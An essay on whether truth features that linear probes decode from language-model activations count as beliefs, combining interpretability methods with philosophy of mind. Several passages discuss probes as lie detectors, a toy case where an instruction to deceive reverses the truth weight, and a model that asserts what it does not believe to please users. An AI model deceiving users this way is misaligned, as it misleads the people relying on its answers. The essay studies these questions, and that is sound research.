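# Decodability and causal use as criteria for attributing beliefs to language models

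## What a truth feature is, and how it could go unused

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. While a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. Since the early 2020s, researchers have found that they can often tell whether the sentence is true by applying a simple classifier to those numbers. Some of them treat the classifier as a way to read what the model believes. Others object that a classifier can recover information the model never uses, and that a belief must have some effect on whatever holds it.

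The disagreement is sharpest when a model repeats a popular misconception. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. They expected models trained to imitate human text to make the same mistakes. The best model they tested, now long superseded, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. One question is about what medieval scholars thought the shape of the Earth was. They thought it was round, but when Li, Patel and colleagues tested LLaMA for *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), the model repeated the familiar story that they thought it was flat. Across the whole set, classifiers applied to the model's internal numbers distinguished true answers from false ones far more accurately than the model produced true answers. Li and colleagues put the difference at 40%, though the two tasks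 are not fully comparable because guessing would classify half the answers correctly.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) supplied true and false answers and scored them in two ways, with a classifier on the model's internal numbers and with P(True), the probability the model's own output gives to a claim being correct. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a version of P(True) in which the model is offered "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, and the probability of A is divided by the sum of the two. Cho and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC, the chance that a random true item gets a higher score than a random false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On TruthfulQA, in four models, the classifiers reached 0.80 to 0.94 and P(True) only 0.44 to 0.64. In the models with a billion parameters or more, the classifiers did best on layers about halfway to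 three-quarters of the way through. But on three ordinary question sets, P(True) in one of the models, Qwen2-7B, reached 0.93 to 0.95, matching a classifier.

Researchers interpret this pattern in opposite ways. Li and colleagues say that the model in a certain sense "knows" the right answer but fails to give it. Cho and colleagues explain P(True)'s poor performance on misconceptions by saying that the output "encodes the belief rather than its correctness". If so, the model believes its false answer, and the classifier has detected something other than that belief.

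### From activations to next-token probabilities

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token gets a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model, and this list passes through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h.

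Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's list separately. Neither step replaces the activation. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

new h = old h + update

The running total is called the residual stream. What an early layer adds to it stays available to every later layer, unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To generate longer text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again.

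Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation for the first word of "The earth is round" cannot reflect the rest of the sentence. Researchers looking for a judgement about the whole statement therefore usually take the activation of its last token. Later layers do not necessarily respond to everything in that activation. A number in it that differs between true and false statements can persist from the middle layers to the last without affecting any of the model's output probabilities.

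### Reading a feature and changing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model. It multiplies each number in h by a weight, sums the products to get w·h, and adds a constant. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the result into a probability. Researchers train the probe by running labelled true and false statements through the model, storing the activations, and adjusting the probe's weights until its scores match the labels. They then test it on statements they held back. The probe's only input is h, and training it doesn't change the model's weights. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares the method to decoding brain scans and reports 94% accuracy for a truth classifier on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

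A truth feature is the direction, or small group of directions, along which a model's activations for true and false statements differ. The feature may encode something other than truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) defines the encoded property as consistency with the majority of the training examples, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead.

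A probe only observes. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Let v be a vector of length one that points along the feature. Ablation removes the feature by replacing h with

h − (h·v)v

where h·v measures how much of h lies along v. The subtraction leaves everything at right angles to v untouched. A probe whose weights point along v is bound to drop to chance afterwards, because every activation now gets the same score from it, so the test of use has to be the model's own output. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), for example, ablating one direction for positive or negative tone destroyed 76% of the above-chance accuracy on a sentiment task. Damage of any kind might hurt a model, so good experiments also remove random directions. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that ablating a sentiment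 direction in Qwen3-8B cost 37.2 percentage points of accuracy, while random directions of equal size cost at most 0.88 points in any of three models.

Steering pushes the activation along the feature instead of taking the feature out:

h + αv

Here α sets the distance and its sign sets the direction. If the output changes for v but not for random directions, the later layers respond to v. However, a large α can take the activation outside the range that ordinary text produces, and the resulting response may never occur in normal operation.

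Activation patching overwrites an activation with a value saved from a real run of the model. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation with the saved one from the same layer and token. If the output changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the difference in that prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it, and an activation can pass either test while failing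 the other.

### Decodable, used, and used as a belief

A truth feature is decodable if a probe can recover it from the model's activations. It is causally used if the model's later computation or output also depends on it in ordinary operation. Use as a belief requires still more. The model must use the feature "in a role appropriate for belief", as Herrmann and Levinstein put it, as information about how things are that combines with other information to determine the output. If a truth feature affected only a model's choice of punctuation, ablating it would change the text, but few people would call it a belief for that reason. Use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

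*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses an analogy to show how information can be decodable without guiding its source. A man forecasts stock prices successfully by reversing the tips of his uncle, who is reliably wrong. The forecasts rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle buys stocks according to his own bad tips, so it makes no sense to call the forecasts his beliefs. The nephew corresponds roughly to a probe, and the uncle to a model. Similarly, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) concludes from experiments on older language systems that linguistic properties "can be incidentally encoded even when not needed for a main task".

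### An example with two coordinates

Imagine a model whose activations hold just two numbers. The coordinate a is +1 if a claim is true and −1 if it is false. The coordinate b is +1 if a typical writer would affirm the claim and −1 if not. The later layers compute a score for affirming the claim,

4b + ka

and the logistic function turns the score into a probability. The number k is the weight those layers give to truth.

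A claim that is false but popular has a = −1 and b = +1, so its score is 4 − k. Ablating a changes the activation from (−1, +1) to (0, +1), which gives a score of 4 for any k. A patch could instead replace only a with its value from a true claim, +1, which gives a score of 4 + k.

| Weight on truth (k) | Chance of affirming the false claim | With a removed | With a set to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
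| 1 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| 6 | 11.9% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |

A probe that reads *a* has an AUROC of 1 in every row, because *a* is in the activation whether or not anything downstream responds to it.

When k = 0, the feature is unused. Removing it or setting it to +1 has no effect, and neither does steering along the direction a by any amount.

With k = 1, the model uses the feature, but popularity outweighs it. The model is 2.9 percentage points less likely to produce the false claim than it would be without a, but it still produces it nearly every time. A researcher who counted only changed answers would record no effect and might conclude that the feature is unused. Steering could change the answer, but only by pushing a below −4, far outside its ordinary values of −1 and +1. That would show that the later layers respond to a, but not that truth ever decides an answer in practice.

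Suppose k is 1 in casual conversation and 6 when the prompt asks for the facts. The chance of affirming the claim then falls from 95.3% to 11.9%, although the activation and the probe's score are the same in both settings. Ablating the feature would change that chance by 2.9 percentage points on casual prompts and by 86.3 on requests for facts. In real models, a feature's weight can vary in roughly this way because later layers combine the feature with the rest of the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that patching results hold only for the prompts tested.

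The weight could also be negative. If an instruction to deceive sets k to −6, a claim that is both true and popular has a score of 4 − 6 = −2, and the model affirms it only 11.9% of the time. The truth feature then has a large effect on the output, but it makes the output less truthful. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a system trying to deceive also does better with more true beliefs, so use cannot simply mean that the feature makes the output more truthful.

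The example is also relevant to the gap that Cho and colleagues measured. On ordinary questions the true answer tends to be the popular one, so a and b agree, and the model answers correctly whether k is 0 or 6. Good results on these questions are therefore little evidence about whether the model uses the truth feature. On questions that involve common misconceptions, a and b disagree. P(True) involves prompting the model to judge whether a claim is correct, and its near-chance scores on TruthfulQA suggest that in those four models, all of 7 billion parameters or fewer, the prompt did not give truth enough weight to outweigh popularity. Only an intervention could show whether that weight was small or zero.

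Interventions are harder to interpret in real activations than in the table. Patching a whole activation changes both a and b. If the replacement comes from a true but unpopular claim, the chance of affirming drops from 98.2% to 1.8% even when k = 0, entirely because of b. Ablation can instead understate a feature's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which take over a task when the component that normally does it is disrupted. In one case they cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. A small effect may therefore mean either that a feature matters little or that other components have compensated for its removal. A probe can also combine used and unused parts in a single score. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, only about 12% of the components the probe weighted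 most were also among those to which the output was most sensitive.

### What depends on the answer

Levinstein and Herrmann describe the attempt to read beliefs off a model's internal state as a form of mind-reading meant to detect lies. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. When a probe classifies a claim as false but the model affirms it, the model appears to be lying. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's advice, or its stated reasons for rejecting a job applicant, might act on that evidence.

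That would be a mistake when k = 0, because the model repeats what people tend to write and the truth feature doesn't affect its output. The charge is more plausible for a model that affirms a misconception in conversation but rejects it when asked for the facts, because in that case the feature the probe reads governs the output. The case of k = 1 is harder. Something in the model works against the false claim, but never enough to prevent it. Whether such a slight influence amounts to disbelief depends on how much a belief must guide its holder's behavior.

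## Whether a belief must guide what a system does

F. P. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, gave the best-known statement of the view that beliefs guide action. In *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript, he called a belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". *The Next Swan*, an essay on his work, explains that he meant beliefs people hold consciously and express in words or images, not mere habits of response, such as an animal's avoidance of food it has learned is harmful. On Ramsey's description, even an accurate map is a belief only if someone steers by it. A truth feature that a probe can read but the model does not use would therefore not count as a belief.

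Ramsey had already given a reason for tying belief to action in *Truth and probability* (1931), which he wrote a few years before the manuscript. He proposed to measure how strongly someone believes something by how far they are prepared to act on it. Strength of feeling would not work as a measure, he argued, because people have almost no feeling about the things they take most for granted. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is probably right, then sees someone across the fields who could tell him whether it is. The surer he is, the less far he will walk to ask.

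Let r be the value of taking the right road, w the value of taking the wrong one, f(x) the cost of walking x yards to ask, and p the traveller's degree of belief that he has chosen correctly. If he asks, he gets r − f(x). If he doesn't, he can expect pr + (1 − p)w. Asking is therefore worthwhile as long as

f(x) < (1 − p)(r − w)

Suppose a traveler is unsure whether he is on the right road and can walk some distance to find out. If d is the greatest distance he would walk, his degree of belief that he is on the right road is p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w), where f(d) is the inconvenience of walking that far, and r and w are the values to him of taking the right and wrong roads. If the right road is worth 10 more to him than the wrong one and he would accept an inconvenience of at most 2 to find out, his degree of belief is 0.8.

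The calculation depends on the traveller's goals as well as his behavior. If he doesn't care where he ends up, he won't cross the field however unsure he is, so we can't infer his beliefs from the distance he walks. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a related method, measuring people's beliefs by offering them bets, fails for language models, which cannot receive the winnings and might not care about them if they could. They propose looking inside the model instead.

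Functional-role accounts generalize Ramsey's idea. They define a belief by what typically causes it, such as perception or testimony, and by what it causes in combination with other mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party. His belief that she will be there and his wish to avoid her together explain why he stays away. If he had wanted to see her, the same belief would have led him to go.

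D. M. Armstrong adopted Ramsey's map in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) and used it to distinguish believing something from merely thinking of it. Suppose one driver imagines that the bridge ahead has collapsed and another believes it. Both represent a collapsed bridge, but only the believer takes another route. If the two representations have the same content, something else must make one of them a belief, and the obvious candidate is what each driver does with it. This seems to me the best argument for requiring use. A probe that detects a representation in a model does not by itself show whether the model believes what is represented, supposes it or is only describing what someone else thinks.

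### Information with too few uses

Stich (1978) argues in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* that having some effect on behavior is still not enough to make a state a belief. He uses "subdoxastic" for states that carry information and help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs. For example, a speaker can tell at once that a sentence is grammatical without being able to say how. Stich assumes, for the sake of the example, that the speaker's mind stores the rules of the grammar and uses them to make this judgment. The rules then affect every such judgment, yet few people would say that the speaker believes them.

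His other examples come from vision. Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye, with part of one copy shifted sideways. They saw the shifted part in front of or behind the rest. Their visual systems must have registered the small difference between the two images, but they had no beliefs about it. E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, and they found her more attractive in the one where he had enlarged her pupils. They generally could not say what differed between the photographs, although they had responded to the difference.

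Stich argues that such states lack two things that beliefs normally have. People have access to their beliefs, meaning that someone who believes p and is willing to cooperate will usually say so when asked. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule r belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes that r belongs to the grammar, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If r is only stored in the part of her mind that processes language, she won't draw that conclusion, even though she uses r whenever she speaks.

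Gilbert Harman had argued that there is some reason to call even retinal stimulations beliefs, because perception involves inference all the way down to the retina and inference relates beliefs to one another. Stich accepts that there may be inference at such low levels but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He says the disagreement isn't just about words, because if we called all these states beliefs, we would need a new term for the ones that people can report and reason from freely.

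*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* discusses people whose behavior conflicts with what they say. It argues that the states behind their words are less well integrated than philosophers assume, and that the states behind their other behavior are better integrated than assumed. If this is right, both kinds of state are only partly integrated, so inferential integration is a matter of degree and Stich's distinction does not give a sharp boundary. The distinction can still separate clear cases, such as the grammar example.

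A truth feature could be subdoxastic in Stich's sense. Suppose it raises the probability of "true" when a prompt asks for a one-word verdict, but has no influence when the model draws a conclusion from the same claim or gives advice that depends on it. Ablating the feature would affect the one-word answers, but the feature would still be more like the stored grammar than like the linguist's belief about that grammar.

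Access raises another difficulty for the claim that a model disbelieves the misconceptions it repeats. When asked, the model affirms them, as we would expect if it believed them. Stich allows that a person may hide a belief on purpose. He also leaves room for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, provided that some mechanism blocks the normal route from belief to assent. This second exception could cover a model whose truth feature normally controls its answers but loses its influence when the model is instructed to deceive. A feature that no later layer ever responds to doesn't qualify, because it has no normal route to assent that could be blocked.

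### Effects that depend on content

An internal state may affect behavior for reasons unrelated to what it represents. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered if they had meant something else or nothing at all. Dretske wanted an account of belief in which meaning helps explain behavior. He proposed that a state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over some movement because of what the state indicates. For example, an animal's internal response to a predator comes to trigger flight because it occurs when predators are near, so the fact that it indicates predators helps explain why the animal now runs.

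Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), compare training a language model with natural selection, since both preserve arrangements that work. If truth helps to predict the next word in encyclopedias, and training therefore strengthens the connection between the model's truth feature and its output, then the feature's relation to truth explains why it has that effect. By contrast, an experimenter who adds a huge vector to an activation may change the output simply by disrupting the computation, whatever the vector represents. The experimenter therefore needs to check that the output changes as it should if the model now treated the claim as true.

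One objection to Dretske is that his account makes belief depend on a system's history. An exact copy of a trained model that came about by chance would behave identically, yet on his account it would have no beliefs. This makes little difference in practice, because every language model in use was trained.

Other philosophers require a consumer, meaning a part of the system that responds to the representation and does its job better when the representation is correct. Nicholas Shea accepted this requirement in *Consumers Need Information* (2007) but argued that, at least in simple systems, the representation must also carry information about the condition it represents, because otherwise its truth would not explain why the consumer succeeds. On this view, a probe can provide evidence that the information is there, but the experimenter still has to find something in the model that uses it.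 The probe doesn't count as the consumer because it is not part of the model.

Rosa Cao set a higher standard for the consumer in *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain* (2012). A consumer must be able to benefit from its responses to a signal and have some flexibility in how it responds. Cao concluded that single neurons hardly qualify and that representing the outside world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism. If she is right, finding that some component in layer 20 multiplies the truth feature by a fixed weight does little to show that the feature has a consumer. A better candidate would be the whole model, or the model together with the software that lets it act, and the experimenter would have to show that this larger system responds to the feature differently in different circumstances.

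Stich, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon later asked in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) whether a neural network has separate beliefs at all. In everyday explanations, one belief can cause an action while another plays no part. Their example is Alice, who wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. It makes sense to say that on this occasion she went there because of the e-mails, and not because of her belief about the assistant.

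Ramsey, Stich and Garon then described a small network that classified 16 simple propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. A second network, trained on the same propositions and one more, had different weights throughout. They could find no part of either network that stored only one proposition, so it made no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused a given answer. They concluded that if human minds work like that, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

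That argument was about networks with a handful of units, and mainly about whether their weights contained separate beliefs. Researchers now look for directions in the activations, where separate features may exist even if no single weight is responsible for them. Removing a truth direction does not quite answer the argument, though, because a direction that marks all sorts of claims as true or false is not a separate belief about any of them, and removing it affects every claim at once. A test closer to the case of Alice would change the feature for one claim only, then check whether the outputs that ought to depend on it change and the others stay the same.

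### Beliefs that lie idle

Alice's belief about her assistant is still a belief even though it didn't affect what she did that morning. Other beliefs never affect what their holders do. Suppose a woman notices that a stranger on a train has a green scarf, and never has occasion to mention it or think of it again. She still believed that the stranger had a green scarf, so a belief doesn't have to affect what its holder does.

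Ramsey anticipated this objection in *Truth and probability*. He claimed only that a belief would lead to action in suitable circumstances, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it. The woman would have said "green" if a detective had asked her about the scarf and she had wanted to help. Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* extends the idea beyond action. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge has a cluster of dispositions, including dispositions to conclude that there is something in the fridge and that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel holds that when a person has many but not all of the dispositions in such a cluster, there is sometimes no simple answer to whether the person has the belief.

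A better reply to the idle belief is to apply the requirement to the kind of state, not to each instance. David Lewis did this for pain in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). He imagined a madman whose pain results from exercise and makes him think about mathematics, but doesn't make him groan or try to stop it. Lewis said the man is still in pain because he is in the state that plays the usual role of pain in his population. By the same reasoning, the woman's belief about the scarf can stay idle for a lifetime and still count as a belief, as long as it belongs to a kind of state she uses all the time.

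This reply could help someone who wants to attribute beliefs to a language model. The model may never receive a prompt for which a claim about the shape of the medieval Earth matters. But if the feature that marks that claim as false also marks thousands of others, and the model uses it to answer questions about them, then the unused instance belongs to a kind that the model uses. An experimenter should therefore test the feature on many claims and many kinds of prompt. Even if a probe succeeds both on claims that the model uses the feature for and on claims that it doesn't, the two sets may not share a kind. The probe could be combining two features, such as one that marks chemistry claims and that the model uses, and another that marks history claims and that the model never uses.

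The scarf case also differs from the misconceptions in TruthfulQA because nobody asked the woman about the scarf, whereas the experimenters asked the models about the misconceptions. A direct question is the most obvious occasion for a belief to have an effect. If a truth feature has none even then, it is hard to maintain that it has only lacked an opportunity. A defender could say that the model aims to continue the text plausibly, so a question is not really an occasion for it to use what it believes. This is possible, but the defender would then have to find another occasion on which the feature does have an effect.

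Galen Strawson raises a more radical objection in *Mental Reality* (1994). He imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, but they have nothing to act with and are not even disposed to behave in one way rather than another. If such creatures are possible, a creature can have beliefs without any disposition to act on them. Roughley says in *Wanting and Affect* that Strawson's main target is the idea that wanting something is a disposition to act, and he thinks Strawson succeeds against it. Many philosophers define belief and desire together, as dispositions to act, so the example is a problem for their account of belief too.

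Milligan explains in *Whimsical Desires* that if the conditions that trigger a disposition can include any change, then everyone who wants something has a disposition to bring it about, so the claim that they have it can never be false. This makes it trivial to reply that the Weather Watchers would act if they could, for example by moving out of the rain if they had legs. Similarly, any decodable feature would affect a language model's output if somebody rewired the later layers to respond to it. The claim that a model can use a feature is therefore meaningful only if it is about the model as it is, in circumstances it really encounters.

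A more promising reply is that the Weather Watchers do use their beliefs, though not for moving about. When one of them sees dark clouds, it expects rain, and if it was hoping for sun, it is disappointed. Its belief about the clouds leads to other beliefs and feelings, as Stich would require. The story refutes the demand for outward behavior, but it does not support the idea that a state could be a belief if nothing in the creature responded to it. A truth feature with no effect on any later computation would be a state of that kind. Strawson also stipulates that his creatures have conscious experiences. Many readers accept them as believers for that reason, and would not accept a language model so easily.

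### Three strengths of the requirement

The arguments so far support three versions of the claim that a belief must guide what a system does. On the first, the model has to use the feature to produce the output in question. On the second, the feature only has to be usable, meaning that it affects the output in some context the model actually encounters. On the third, the model has to use the feature together with goals and other information, as Jay uses his belief about the party.

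Usability is the weakest of the three versions. Any feature that affects this output or combines with the model's goals is usable, but a usable feature may do neither. The table applies the three versions to the two-coordinate example, where k is the weight that the later layers give to truth.

| Requirement | Unused: k is always 0 | Outweighed: k is always 1 | Context-dependent: k is 1 in conversation and 6 when the prompt asks for facts |
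|---|---|---|---|
| Used in this output | No | Yes, but it never decides the answer | Yes, and it decides the answer when the prompt asks for facts |
| Usable in some context the model meets | No | Yes, but only slightly | Yes |
| Used together with goals and other information | No | Not shown | Plausible, depending on why k changes |

The unused feature fails every version of the requirement. But if k were 0 for this prompt and 6 for some others, the feature would be idle here and usable elsewhere, like the belief about the scarf, and only the first version would rule it out. I think that counts against the first version, because it would make beliefs come and go depending on whether they were relevant, and we don't talk about people's beliefs that way.

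The outweighed feature is a harder case, because other things can overrule a belief without its ceasing to be one. A smoker who believes that smoking is dangerous may still smoke every day. We say he believes it because he worries about his lungs, advises his children not to start and buys more life insurance. The example describes no similar effects of the feature. Its weight is 1 in every context, including those where only the truth matters, so it looks more like a faint influence than a belief that something else keeps overruling. Since k measures how much influence the feature has, not how confident the model is, a low k wouldn't show that the model disbelieves the claim a little, even if belief comes in degrees.

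The context-dependent feature is the strongest candidate for a belief, but it matters why k changes. A man may tell his grandchildren that a dragon lives in the hills and deny it an hour later in a survey of local wildlife. His belief about dragons has hardly any influence on the story and a great deal on the survey. His different aims in the two situations explain why he says different things, so we needn't suppose that his belief has changed. We can explain the model's behavior in the same way if k rises when the user asks for facts or is going to rely on the answer, or when a mistake would have serious consequences, but not if k rises because the prompt contains a semicolon.

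Stich's example of grammar and Dretske's example of the soprano both suggest that usability is too weak a requirement. A stored rule of grammar is usable, and so is a feature that alters punctuation, but neither is a belief. The third version excludes both. It should not require every belief to combine with some goal on every occasion, because that would bring back the problem of idle beliefs. The arguments support requiring that, in contexts the model encounters, the feature would combine with goals and other information when they make it relevant. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use is close to this.

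### Belief as a pattern of behavior

Some philosophers don't think that a belief is an inner state. Goldstein and Levinstein describe interpretationism, the view of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, on which a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior is sufficiently complex and they best explain it. Owens (2014) holds that having a belief is only a matter of being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, and Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, rejects both the idea that believing is a kind of representing and the idea that a belief is a cause of action. On these views, a truth feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. A model that answered, planned and corrected itself as a believer that the Earth is round would do so would have that belief even if no probe could find the feature, while a perfect truth feature without such behavior would not be enough. Colin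 McGinn objects in *Behaviorism Re-Refuted* that behavior is only one of the mind's many effects, alongside electrical fields around the brain, and asks why we should define the mind by that effect rather than another. An interpretationist can answer that we talk about beliefs to explain what people do, not to explain electrical fields. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief do not require an inner representation of truth. Their reason for looking for one is practical, since researchers have limited evidence from a model's behavior but can inspect every number inside it.

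### How far language models meet the condition

Goldstein and Levinstein consider separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong, but they call the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

Their discussion of representations takes from Jerry Fodor the condition that a representation must have effects, and they ask whether the features that probes find might be "epiphenomenal", or without effects. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a sufficiently powerful probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board itself.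 Alternatively, the model might keep track of the board while the probe relied on other information that the model does not use. The researchers therefore edited the activations so that the probe's reading of a square changed. The model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board, which is good evidence that it was using what the probe had found.

Fodor also required representations to have effects that make sense in terms of ordinary reasoning. It is less clear whether Othello-GPT meets this requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein mention later work suggesting that it chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules, and they acknowledge that this may make its behavior less psychological. The example also concerns the state of a board rather than the truth of a sentence. Goldstein and Levinstein say they do not yet have a full answer to whether language models label sentences as true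 or false and use those labels to decide what to write.

For the condition that beliefs guide action, Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to believe that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. One might doubt that producing text is enough of an action. They reply that a human who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires, and that some models control robots anyway. They also cite experiments with older versions of ChatGPT in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer, but ChatGPT-4 did not change its offers. ChatGPT-3's higher offers could be explained by what it had learned about the other role, or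 by simple imitation of the earlier conversation.

Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and software tools, provide better evidence. They divide a task into steps, write code, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. A test result affects the agent's next step because of what the agent is trying to achieve, so information does seem to combine with a goal here. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless give several reasons for caution: the user's instructions supply the goal, an agent begins each session without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt, instead of one coherent set of aims.

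The first two reasons seem to me weak arguments against belief. An accountant who works toward her employer's goals has beliefs about the accounts, and a patient who forgets each day's events overnight still has beliefs during the day. The last reason is more serious. It is related to what Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat, which is that language models can behave very differently when someone rephrases a question slightly. If no stable goal guides what a model does, there may be nothing for its beliefs to serve.

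They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that an agent playing chess need have nothing in common with one writing poetry. Or the model may have a constant aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe to achieve that aim. The second answer requires evidence of what the model believes that doesn't come from what it says. A probe reading can't provide this by itself, because we would still need to show that the feature it reads is a belief. The first answer avoids that problem but makes each belief very short-lived, and it doesn't explain answers that change within a single conversation for no apparent reason.

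Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for those who, like Fodor and Dretske, identify beliefs with inner representations that play the right role, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings in full. But they raise the problem of instability here too, asking whether representations can count as beliefs if they do not stably guide behavior across prompts. If stability means having the same influence everywhere, the requirement is too strict, since the man with the dragon story would fail it. Researchers would do better to vary a prompt's purpose and wording separately and measure the truth feature's influence each time. If that influence changed with the purpose of the prompt but not with its wording, that would be a good sign that the model was using the feature as a belief.

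## Four proposed criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein published their four criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2025. They don't expect any real representation to satisfy them perfectly. All four criteria come in degrees, and the better a representation does on them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

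Herrmann and Levinstein use "helpful" partly to mean helpful to researchers. They want a representation that plays the role of a belief inside the model and that people can also find and interpret. States that guided a model just as beliefs would, but in a form too complex for anyone to interpret, would not satisfy them.

They look inside the model because they think its behavior is too limited a basis for attributing beliefs to it. The models they had in mind made no long-term plans and output only probabilities for the next token. Coding agents now do much more than that, so this part of the argument is dated.

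### Accuracy

To be accurate, a representation must give mostly correct readings on settled facts that the model should have learned. If the readings are degrees of belief, researchers can grade them with a rule such as the Brier score. This rule gives a reading of x a penalty of (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false, so a reading of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 for a true claim and 0.81 for a false one.

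Accuracy is a criterion because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. If a feature often misrepresented the facts without hurting performance, something else would have to explain the model's success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a stranger whose language we don't know. We would begin by assuming that the stranger is mostly right about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, rather than about monetary policy. For the same reason, they exclude "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "humans have free will" from the test set.

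Settled facts are usually also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. If the test uses only such facts, a probe that detects any of these properties will score high on accuracy. Some early probes with high accuracy failed on statements that contained negations.

### Coherence

A coherent representation fits together as a set of beliefs should. For degrees of belief, that means obeying the rules of probability, at least roughly:

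P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The same probe must also work on compound sentences. If it works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also work on the two joined by "and", in either order. It should give the same reading for paraphrases, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".

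Herrmann and Levinstein draw partly on theories of rational belief, which generally require probabilistic coherence, and partly on the requirements of measurement. If rewording a claim changes the measurement, we cannot tell what the model believes. Coherence is also easier to test than accuracy, because researchers don't need to know the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

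Coherence alone is far too weak a criterion, because a feature can be coherent without tracking what is actually true. The claims that are true in a possible world where Napoleon won at Waterloo obey all the rules above, so a feature that tracked them would be perfectly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein give "believed by most Westerners" as another example, though it is coherent only up to a point. If 60% of people accept A and 60% accept B, as few as 20% may accept both. A feature that tracked majority opinion would then classify A and B as true individually but "A and B" as false. A sufficiently demanding test could detect this inconsistency.

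### Uniformity

Uniformity requires one decoding scheme to work across topics. A probe that reads beliefs about the sizes of numbers should also read beliefs about the locations of cities. If the model used the same direction for both but reversed it for cities, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two schemes.

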